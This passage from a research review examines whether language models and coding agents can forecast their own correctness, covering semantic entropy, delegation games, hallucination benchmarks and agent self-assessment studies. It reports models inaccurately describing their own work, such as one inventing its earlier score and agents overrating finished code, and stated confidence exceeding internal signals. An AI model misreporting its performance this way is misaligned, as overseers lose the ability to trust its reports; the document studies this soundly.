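Here pₖ is the share of answers in cluster k. Suppose the five answers to the rodeo question are "It was Texas", "Texas", "The state of Texas", "Texas did" and "Wyoming". Four mean the same thing, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2:

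H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50

*HalluScan* (2026) normalizes this entropy as SRI's confidence formula does, by dividing it by its maximum. Here the maximum is ln 5, or 1.61, and the result is 0.31. Entropy computed over the exact wordings would be at its maximum, because no two answers use the same words.

Five answers give only a rough estimate of semantic entropy. A model that names Texas 70% of the time has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of doing so in all five answers, which would make its estimated semantic entropy zero. With ten answers, the chance falls to about 3%.

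In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tried to detect *confabulations*, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. Most of their tests used ten answers per question. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, and 0.687 for a predictor trained on internal activations. The trained predictor also got worse when the test questions differed from its training questions. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller for today's models.

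Errors in clustering can cause false alarms. One model, asked when a television service launched, answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, and the software treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Long texts need extra steps. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

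All this sampling takes a lot of computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a simple linear model to estimate semantic entropy from internal activations, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to reduce the computation needed.

### Answers that are consistently wrong

If all five answers had named Texas, the semantic entropy would have been zero even though the answer was wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with such errors, which a model might learn from a common misconception in its training data.

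Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, address this problem by asking other models too. The work came mainly from MIT. They score the similarity of any two answers, with 1 for the same meaning, and compute:

Own uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

Total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

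Cross-model term = total uncertainty − own uncertainty

Suppose one model always gives the same wrong answer, Texas, so its own uncertainty is zero. Of four other models, one also always names Texas and the other three each name a different state. If different states count as completely dissimilar, the total uncertainty is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, all of it from the cross-model term. But if all four name Texas, the total is zero and the method misses the error.

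The researchers call a model's own uncertainty aleatoric and the cross-model term epistemic. The first label fits poorly with the usual definition of aleatoric uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more data can't reduce. If a model guesses a different state each time because it has never read about Idaho's hall of fame, more data would remove the variation.

The main tests used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. On every task, total uncertainty predicted errors better on average than own uncertainty did with the same number of sampled answers. The largest gain was 0.15 in AUROC, on questions that combine facts from several documents. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest own uncertainty, wrong answers had a significantly higher cross-model term than right ones, so the method detects some of the confident errors it was designed to detect.

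On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58, still close to chance, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method also works poorly when a question has many good answers, as in summarization, because competent models then give different answers without being wrong. Models that share training data may also share its mistakes. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, answering only the 80% of questions with the lowest total uncertainty gave 73% accuracy, compared with 75% when the questions were selected by the model's own uncertainty. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the limited gains on TruthfulQA to multiple valid answers, but shared misconceptions could have the same effect.

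### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A language model may forecast which questions it can answer by using what it has learned about which questions are hard in general, without any information about what it knows. In the same way, a student who has never taken a chemistry exam can guess that a question about quantum orbitals is harder than one about water.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size and design, A and B, trained on different data. The informative questions are those that only one of them answered correctly, of which there were 650 for A and 826 for B:

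| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher forecasts for the questions it got right itself, which suggests that P(IK) measures more than general difficulty. If it measured only general difficulty, A and B should give the same average within each column. The gaps are only about 5 to 7 points, however, so most of what P(IK) measures could still be general difficulty.

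In a second test, the researchers trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted its own results better than A predicted them (AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846), but the two were equally good at predicting A's results (0.863 each).

### The Delegate Game

Monkeys cannot report how sure they are, so psychologists let them skip trials and check whether they skip the ones they would have failed. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this test to language models. *Metacognition* is the ability to monitor and control one's own mental states. Ackerman distrusts self-reports because models were trained on so many human descriptions of introspection that they can imitate them convincingly.

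In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a simulated teammate, and the aim is to maximize the team's correct answers. The model first sees 50 earlier questions with its own answers and a record of which ones the teammate got right. Suppose the model and the teammate each know half the answers, independently. The team scores 50% if the model delegates at random, but 75% if it delegates exactly the questions it would get wrong, because the teammate gets half of those right.

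Ackerman tested 17 models from six companies, released between February 2024 and August 2025. They included GPT-5 without its reasoning mode, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 3. The test used 447 hard science questions from GPQA and 500 questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Ackerman first recorded each model's answers outside the game, then checked whether the model tended to keep the questions it had got right.

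To separate self-knowledge from question difficulty, Ackerman used *partial correlations*, which measure how closely two things are related after removing what a third explains. Let a be the decision to answer, c whether the earlier answer was correct, and d how easy the question looks:

Partial correlation = (r_ac − r_ad × r_cd) / √((1 − r_ad²)(1 − r_cd²))

Suppose the correlation between answering a question and its apparent easiness (r_ad) is 0.6, and the correlation between being right and apparent easiness (r_cd) is 0.5. Apparent easiness alone would then produce a correlation between answering and being right (r_ac) of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so an r_ac of 0.30 is no evidence of self-knowledge. If r_ac is 0.45, the partial correlation controlling for apparent easiness is (0.45 − 0.30)/0.69, or about 0.22.

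Ackerman controlled for several such cues at once, including the question's subject and length, the type of answer, and GPQA's human difficulty ratings. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models still had significant partial correlations, but the highest was only 0.3, and few models succeeded on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better. Results did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions.

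Those correlations may understate what the models can do. A model can be confident and wrong, and when models chose to answer in the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their earlier ones. Ackerman therefore also compared the decisions with the entropy of the earlier token probabilities, using only the multiple-choice questions and the models that return these probabilities. The strongest partial correlation was nearly 0.5, so a model's earlier uncertainty explained at most about a quarter of the variation in its decisions that remained after the controls.

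Few models used this ability to raise their scores. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever led its team to a higher score than the better of the two players would have got alone. The gain was 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. Some models hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, and GPT-5 delegated least. Others followed misleading cues. Several, for example, delegated more when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

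The models' explanations support Ackerman's distrust of self-reports. When the prompt allowed explanations, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes made up its score on the earlier questions, giving 22% in one explanation and 64% in another. Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were. Their stated confidence depended more on surface cues than their decisions in the game did and, in most cases, less on their earlier uncertainty.

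### Can a model predict its own answer?

A model could know that it can answer a question without knowing what its answer will be. Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests for the second kind of knowledge. The model receives a question it has already answered, with a statement that its earlier answer was wrong and a request for a different one. The prompt does not include the earlier answer, but a model that can work out what it would have answered should avoid repeating it.

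Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, in which the prompt claims that the earlier response was lost in transmission. The score is:

(change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 52% in the game, its score is 32/80, or 0.4. The best scores from actual models were about 0.5.

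A model might also raise its score by guessing at random, picking an implausible option or adding noise to its choices. Ackerman checked for these strategies in the models that return token probabilities. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the project, found that when GPT-4o changed its answer, it switched to its original second choice 73% of the time on factual questions and 44% of the time on science questions. Choosing at random among the three other options would give 33%. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both question sets. Because all three come from OpenAI, Ackerman suggests that the later stages of training affect this ability.

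Models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain. This is hard to explain by self-prediction, because a confident answer should be the easiest to predict and therefore to avoid. The criticism in the prompt may simply make models more likely to abandon answers they were unsure of.

### Twenty models with similar confidence

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (May 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the rival explanation. The study collected yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 leading models on six benchmarks and tested whether models that differed in confidence also differed in performance. On questions about facts and information retrieval, a single factor common to all the models explained most of the variation in confidence. After the researchers removed the questions on which all models agreed, the relationship between confidence and performance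 collapsed on every benchmark.

The 2026 study used stated judgments, which Ackerman also found to depend heavily on surface cues, so its findings do not directly contradict Ackerman's. The judgments also left out some information that the models had written down. On half the benchmarks, a simple statistical model using surface features of the written reasoning made better predictions than the typical language model's own repeated judgments.

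But the study exposes a gap in Ackerman's controls. Language models don't necessarily find the same questions hard as people do. A fact that many people know but few websites mention would be difficult for every model, and a model that had learned this pattern could pass Ackerman's test without any information about itself. A stricter test would also control for other models' success rate on each question.

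The Delegate Game has other limits. Developers may have trained some models to recognize topics on which they do badly, and behavior alone cannot show what happens inside a network. A follow-up experiment, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, examined the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Training on the game's answer-or-delegate choices also improved the model's stated confidence, and altering the relevant activations changed that confidence but mostly not the accuracy of its answers. This is better evidence that a model can use an internal signal when it reports confidence, but the signal could still represent the general difficulty of a question. A July 2026 survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, concludes that models can assess themselves with some success but that substantial gaps remain.

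How much the dispute matters depends on how the forecast is used. A forecast that reflects only general difficulty can help a user decide which answers to check, but not which of two models to use for a question. Suppose each model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and both get the same 60 right. If each model's confidence reflected its own strengths, picking the more confident model for each question would give 80 correct answers. If their confidence reflected only general difficulty, it would give no reason to prefer either model, and the user would get about 70. DARPA wanted CAML to help with this kind of choice.

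### Declining to answer

A model that recognizes a question it can't answer should decline it, because answering anyway can cause harm. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations that AI had made up, compared with roughly 200 a year earlier.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models invent an answer when they don't know the right one. Its hallucination rate leaves out the questions that a model gets right:

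Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

A model that answers 50 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 has given wrong answers to 10 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly. Its rate on this measure is 20%, although only 10% of all its responses are wrong. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, listed rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. Some of the most capable models therefore guessed most of the time when they didn't know the answer.

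In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then unreleased, scored 4.2% on version 1.1 of the benchmark. Voss reports that this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The June figures may not be comparable because the benchmark version changed. If the rate was still defined the same way, a model with 45 right answers out of 100 and a rate of 4.2% would give only about two wrong answers and decline the other 53 questions.

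That is a large practical improvement, but a low hallucination rate can also come from declining questions the model could have answered. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. It declines 29 of the 30 it would get wrong, but also 25 of the 70 it would get right. It then has 45 right answers and one wrong one. Of the 55 questions it didn't get right, it answered only one, so its hallucination rate is 1/55, or 1.8%. To measure how well the model distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't, a tester would also have to make it answer the questions it declined.

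Error rates are even harder to interpret as evidence of self-knowledge. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra cut factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7% on the company's internal tests. A model can do this by knowing more, declining more often, or both.

Difficulty also predicts mistakes poorly when all the questions look easy. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests how often models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported on December 4 that the top score was 92.4%. Such scores depend on the number of repetitions, since a model that is right 99% of the time on a question has only a 90% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. Repeated sampling could reveal some of these occasional errors, but few users would pay for ten answers to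 a question that looks too easy to need checking.

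## Whether language model agents can predict their success on tasks

A language model *agent* carries out a task by running commands, reading the results and editing files, often over dozens of steps, until it decides that it has finished. A manager who hands a software bug to an agent, like a dispatcher who sends out a truck, wants to know beforehand how likely the machine is to succeed. For software, the competence standard is usually a set of hidden tests that the finished code must pass.

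Most of the agents that researchers have tested predict far higher success rates than they achieve. Their ability to predict which tasks they will fail ranges from moderate to almost none.

### Forecasts before any work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated how likely it was to solve each task in one attempt and, in a separate conversation, wrote the code. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that failing after predicting success would have very bad consequences, but every model still overestimated its success rate.

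Most models had an AUROC above 0.5, so they could distinguish solvable from unsolvable tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, but the more capable Claude models were less overconfident than other Claude models and tended to have higher AUROCs. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

The researchers turned off hidden reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it writes a visible answer. With it on, a model could have solved the whole task before forecasting whether it would succeed. But the results may understate how well the same models could forecast with hidden reasoning on.

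### Nine contracts

The second experiment tied the forecasts to money by offering a model nine contracts in a row, each for one coding task. The model earned $1 for a correct solution, lost $1 for an incorrect one, and could decline a contract at no cost. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from its failures.

Barkan and colleagues took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They built one nine-task sequence for each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the tasks overall were solvable. A model that accepts every contract or declines every contract makes no profit on average. A perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 over the nine.

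If p is the chance of success, accepting a contract is worth:

Expected profit = p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1

Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance of success on every contract, but the true rate is 50%. At 80%, each contract would earn an average of 60 cents, so the model accepts all nine. Its estimated total profit is $5.40, but its true expected profit is zero. If a failure cost $2, the estimated profit would still be 40 cents per contract (0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $2), but the model would lose an average of 50 cents on each (0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2). The mistake is in the estimate, because accepting would be the right choice if the chance of success were 80%.

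Barkan and colleagues found that real models make this kind of mistake. Their decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. For each level of accumulated profit, the researchers looked for a threshold, such that the model accepted contracts with estimates above it and declined the others. These thresholds correctly predicted most decisions. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive:

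p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here p is the threshold, w is the profit so far and u(w) is the value the model places on that profit. If the threshold is 70% at zero profit, and u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −0.7/0.3 = −2.33, so losing a dollar would count 2.33 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse.

The researchers also treat it as a sign of rationality that u rises with profit. But the equation can be rearranged:

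p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

If one dollar adds value, so does the next, whatever the thresholds are, so even erratic thresholds would pass this test. The evidence comes instead from how consistently the models kept to the thresholds. Each model also wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, which may have made the two more likely to agree.

Some models learned from experience. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made almost nothing. Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it made money because it became more selective, not because it got better at telling which tasks it could solve. Suppose a model gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, and can solve 35 of the 50 contracts it rates highest and 15 of the other 50. If it accepts all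 100, it breaks even. If it accepts only the top 50, it makes 35 − 15 = $20 with the same ranking. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures.

The choice of tasks limits what the contracts show about self-knowledge. The researchers left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed, so a model could have scored perfectly by knowing only which tasks are hard for language models in general.

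### Forecasts during the work

The third experiment used 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a bug in an existing codebase. The agent could make up to 70 *tool calls*, such as running a command. After each call, it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

Barkan and colleagues expected these forecasts to improve as the agents became familiar with the task. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Four models were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after the first step. Models with hidden reasoning turned on did no better than the others.

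The Sonnet models' discrimination first rose and then fell below its starting level. They quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, then slowly gained confidence on the others too. For example, an agent might start with 60% confidence on every task. Midway, it might give 85% to the tasks it will solve and 65% to those it will fail, and by the end 90% and 88%. A manager could tell the two groups apart more easily from the midway forecasts than from the final ones.

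Confidence moved the other way in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), which used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, inspected the first agent's progress at three points:

| Model | Forecast at 25% of steps | At 50% | At 75% | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
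| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

Average confidence fell towards the actual success rate, and Claude's fell below it. But confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drops did little to help predict which runs would fail. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points against 38. Stopping the runs with the largest drops would, if anything, have canceled successful ones.

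Agents may give useful warnings of failure only near the end of a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents' confidence on long tasks predicted failure weakly at first and much better as they approached completion. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. The calibration error of 0.46 nearly equaled the average overconfidence, which happens only if forecasts are too high at practically every level of confidence. At completion, average confidence was still 65%. A late warning can help a manager decide whether to accept the result, but by then the agent has used most of the time and money.

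### Reviewing finished work

Kaddour and colleagues also collected forecasts before and after the work. The assessing agent could read the code but not run the tests. In another version, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
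| Forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the finished code than before the work started. The researchers suggest that plausible code raises the models' confidence. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The first forecast gave a 45% chance of success, because the exact name of the setting would be hard to know without an outside reference. After seeing a tidy solution, the assessing agent raised its forecast to 82%, but the solution failed.

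This explanation is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards, and none of the three before-and-after differences was significant on its own. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, which leaves few successes to compare with the failures. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger. GPT's average forecast was 73%, far above the 95% Wilson interval of 26% to 45% for its 35 successes in 100 tasks.

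The nine sets of forecasts in the table had Brier scores from 0.26 to 0.77. Forecasting 50% for every task would have scored 0.25, better than any of them.

Asking the models to look for bugs lowered the forecasts they made after the work by 12 to 15 points on average and raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's forecasts fell by nearly the same amount for code that passed (11 points) and code that failed (12 points), so they became lower without getting better at separating the two. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points for code that passed and 18 for code that failed, and Claude's by 8 and 16. This suggests that those two models were finding real faults, although neither difference was significant.

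In one case, an agent added a single line to make a library catalog return an extra identifier, but the change failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer that looked for bugs had given it 25%, after finding that a later step would still drop the identifier.

### Recalibration and discrimination

If an agent is always too confident, an engineer can correct its forecasts using past results. A common method is *Platt scaling*:

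Corrected forecast = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

Here s is the stated forecast, and the engineer chooses a and b to fit the agent's record. Kaddour and colleagues found that this adjustment reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The error was 0.30 with the bug-finding prompt.

This correction fixes the average but adds no discrimination. Suppose an agent states 80% for 50 tasks and solves 20 of them, and states 66% for another 50 and solves 15. Its average forecast is 73% and its success rate is 35%, the same as GPT's. The corrected forecasts are 40% and 30%:

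| | Stated forecasts | Corrected forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 38 points | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0.38 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.225 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The correction keeps the tasks in the same order as long as a is positive, so the AUROC does not change. With or without the correction, a reviewer with time to check 50 results would choose the lower-rated group and catch 35 of the 65 failures. Choosing at random would catch 32 or 33. The corrected Brier score is barely better than the 0.2275 that a constant forecast of 35% would get.

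The corrected forecasts are still useful for deciding whether to use the agent at all, but they depend on the next tasks being like the earlier ones. If the next batch is easier and the agent solves 60% of it, forecasts of 30% and 40% will be about 25 points too low on average.

Better discrimination requires better use of information about each task, which an agent might learn through training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at every step. Part of the reward was:

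Reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. The formula is one minus the Brier score, so it rewards honest forecasts. In simulated household tasks, training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. On recorded runs from three environments, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

The step number and the length of the agent's output explain part of that gain. A predictor that used only these two had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 on the same runs. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained model's AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.81, so its confidence contained some further information.

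The trained agent could recognize from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, which helps a manager choose what to delegate. It was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail, an ability that would help an agent abandon a bad attempt and start again.

More accurate self-assessment is not always desirable. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack may reveal itself through a failed action, so an agent that can predict its failures is more useful to an attacker.

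### Tasks that combine several subjects

A task may need several skills at once, such as law and arithmetic. If a model has a 75% chance of getting each of two independent parts right, its chance of getting both right is 56%. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models on 112 tasks that covered every pair of eight subject areas. Every model's confidence averaged above 73%, but its accuracy was below 54%.

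Wang also measured how much worse the forecasts were for combined tasks than for a single subject:

Excess error = |forecast − accuracy| for both parts − |forecast − accuracy| for one part

If a model forecasts 85% on combined tasks and gets 40% right, the gap is 45 points. If it forecasts 75% on one subject and gets 70% right, the gap is 5 points. The excess error is the difference between the two gaps, or 40 points. Average excess error for the 16 models ranged from 43 to 76 points.

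In another experiment, Wang counted how often models went ahead with work in their weak subjects and got it wrong. They did so 60.0% of the time with no information about their record and 60.5% with their own scores in the prompt. Adding instructions on how to use the scores reduced the rate to 51.4%. When separate software made the decision and sent work in weak subjects elsewhere, the rate fell to 14.3%.

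The last reduction in confident failures is partly built into the measure, which does not count a failure if the model hands the task over. Total success is a fairer test, and it rose from 37.3% to 47.5% with outside help that was right about half the time. This gain is real, but much smaller than one would expect from the fall in confident failures.

The result with scores alone seems to conflict with the contract experiment, in which some models became more selective after failures. The models in that experiment saw each failed task and lost money on it, while Wang's models saw only a summary of their scores. Wang's figures also need some caution because most of the tasks were artificial and only one of the 16 models was a leading proprietary one. In addition, the text gives the highest baseline rate of confident failure as 93.7%, but the table of results lists a rate of 100%.

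A model's past record on a subject may be a poor guide to its success on new tasks in that subject. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, studied models that predicted missing facts in data tables. For GPT-4o mini, 81% of the variation in performance was between questions about the same table, and 19% was between tables. Good results on one question about a set of medical records would therefore be weak evidence that the model will do well on the next. Models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were also comparatively unreliable.

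### Evidence from newer models

The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kaddour and colleagues published their study in February 2026. By the end of that year, newer models had overtaken the ones in both studies. Two studies from October 2026 partly update these results.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models to predict their success at tasks such as configuring a server through typed commands. One of them, GLM-5.2, is among the strongest models with downloadable weights, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal device.

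| Model | Success, easier tasks | Overconfidence | Success, harder tasks | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

The strongest model was the least overconfident, but its Brier score on the easier tasks was 0.21, worse than the 0.20 or better it would have scored by always forecasting 72.8%. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

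GLM-5.2 was more useful as a judge of finished work. Suvarna and colleagues had it choose the most promising of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each of the easier tasks. Its choices were correct for 64.6% of the tasks, compared with 42% for random choices and 85% for a perfect judge.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch and then score their own work. Hidden tests determined the true scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself more than 90 for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points, so overconfidence is not inevitable. On one very large program, though, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70 when their true scores were 7 and 14.5.

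None of these studies tested how well the strongest models of late 2026 forecast their success. The closest evidence comes from Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, who asked Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra only how long a task would take. Both models gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, while the median task took Fable 13 minutes and Astra 10. Typical forecasts were off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable and 2.9 for Astra, and were more often too long than too short. These results don't show how well the newest models predict success, because an agent can overestimate the time it needs and still be overconfident about the result.

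### CAML's measures applied to agents

These studies leave much of DARPA's question open because they mostly tested one of CAML's four measures, *fidelity*, which is whether the stated level of performance is accurate. Testing fidelity requires only forecasts and results, and the agents did badly on it in most of the studies.

Measuring *coverage* would require a list of the conditions that affect an agent, such as unclear instructions, missing documentation or an unreliable tool. A tester could then check how many the agent identifies. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide part of such a list in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They propose comparing agents' accuracy with and without each of several changes, including tool failures, different data formats and reworded instructions. But none of these studies measured coverage by asking agents to name the conditions that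 would make them fail.

*Correctness*, in Israelsen and colleagues' sense, would require an agent to predict the effect of each condition. An agent could do this well even with poor fidelity. If tool failures cut its success rate from 60% to 45% and it forecast 80% and 65%, each forecast would be 20 points too high, but the agent would have predicted the 15-point drop exactly.

Suvarna and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether the models' forecasts account for task difficulty. Between the easier and harder sets, GLM-5.2's success rate fell by 10.5 points and its average forecast by about 8.5. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by 23.6 points and its average forecast by about 21.6. The models therefore predicted most of the effect of difficulty, although they were overconfident on both sets. Nobody in these studies ran the same check for other conditions, such as tool failures.

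Planer and Sierchio's version of correctness would require an agent to predict its strategy, for example that it will first reproduce the bug, then change two files and run the tests. A tester could compare this plan with the agent's log, which would be easier than interpreting the activations of BAE's network. However, these studies scored only predictions of success, quality or time.

*Reliability*, or whether an agent keeps to the success rate it states, has been measured only in part. Testing it requires running the agent repeatedly on the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues do this to measure consistency, which they define as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on one task. Consistency is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 for one that succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. It doesn't show whether an agent keeps to its stated rate,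 because an agent that states 50% and succeeds half the time does so but scores 0. Rabanser and colleagues' broader reliability score, which also covers robustness and the quality of forecasts, improved only slightly over 24 months of new releases across 15 models and two benchmarks.

Planer and Sierchio judge reliability against an operator's requirement, which benchmarks do not supply. If a manager required 90% of repairs to pass the hidden tests, all three agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested would fall far short, however accurate their forecasts were. An agent with good discrimination might still meet the requirement by accepting only the repairs it was likely to complete. CAML's measures did not cover such selective agents, and when an agent declines a task, there is normally no result to compare with its forecast. Barkan and colleagues avoided that problem in the contract experiment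 by establishing beforehand which tasks the models could solve.

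## Saying honestly how sure one is

A model that reports 95% confidence in every answer may have a poor estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct, or it may contain a much better estimate that its stated confidence does not reflect. Engineers would fix these two faults differently, but a user sees the same "95%" in both cases.

In the defense systems, a fixed formula computed the report from measurements or simulations. A language model instead writes "95%" the same way it writes the rest of its answer, so any training that rewards some texts over others can change the percentage too. The third premise of CAML, that a machine reports its predictions truthfully, therefore needs separate evidence.

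### Sincere, calibrated and right

*Calibration* can be judged only over many answers, although each answer can be judged *right* or wrong on its own. Here, a confidence statement is *sincere* if it matches the confidence revealed by the model's internal activity or other behavior, which implies nothing about intentions.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, call sincerity in this sense *faithful calibration*. They estimate a model's *intrinsic confidence* from how well its answers agree when it answers the same question repeatedly. Four cases show how sincerity and calibration can come apart:

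| Case | Intrinsic confidence | Stated confidence | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and calibrated | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Sincere but mistaken | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Words surer than the internal signal | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Calibrated but not sincere | 90% | 60% | 60% |

Any of these models can be right or wrong about a particular question. The model in the top row gives three wrong answers in ten without misleading anybody, and the one that overstates its confidence is still right more than half the time. A model that answers Texas every time someone asks about the rodeo hall of fame, and states 100% confidence, is reporting its confidence honestly even though its answer is wrong.

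An engineer can produce the bottom row with Platt scaling, by replacing every stated 90% with 60%. This helps a user decide which answers to check, but it may not help them predict what the model will do, because a model with an intrinsic confidence of 90% may still go ahead without asking for help.

There is good evidence that many models state more confidence than their internal signals support. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, even though their activations contain useful information about confidence. The paper calls this a "readout failure".

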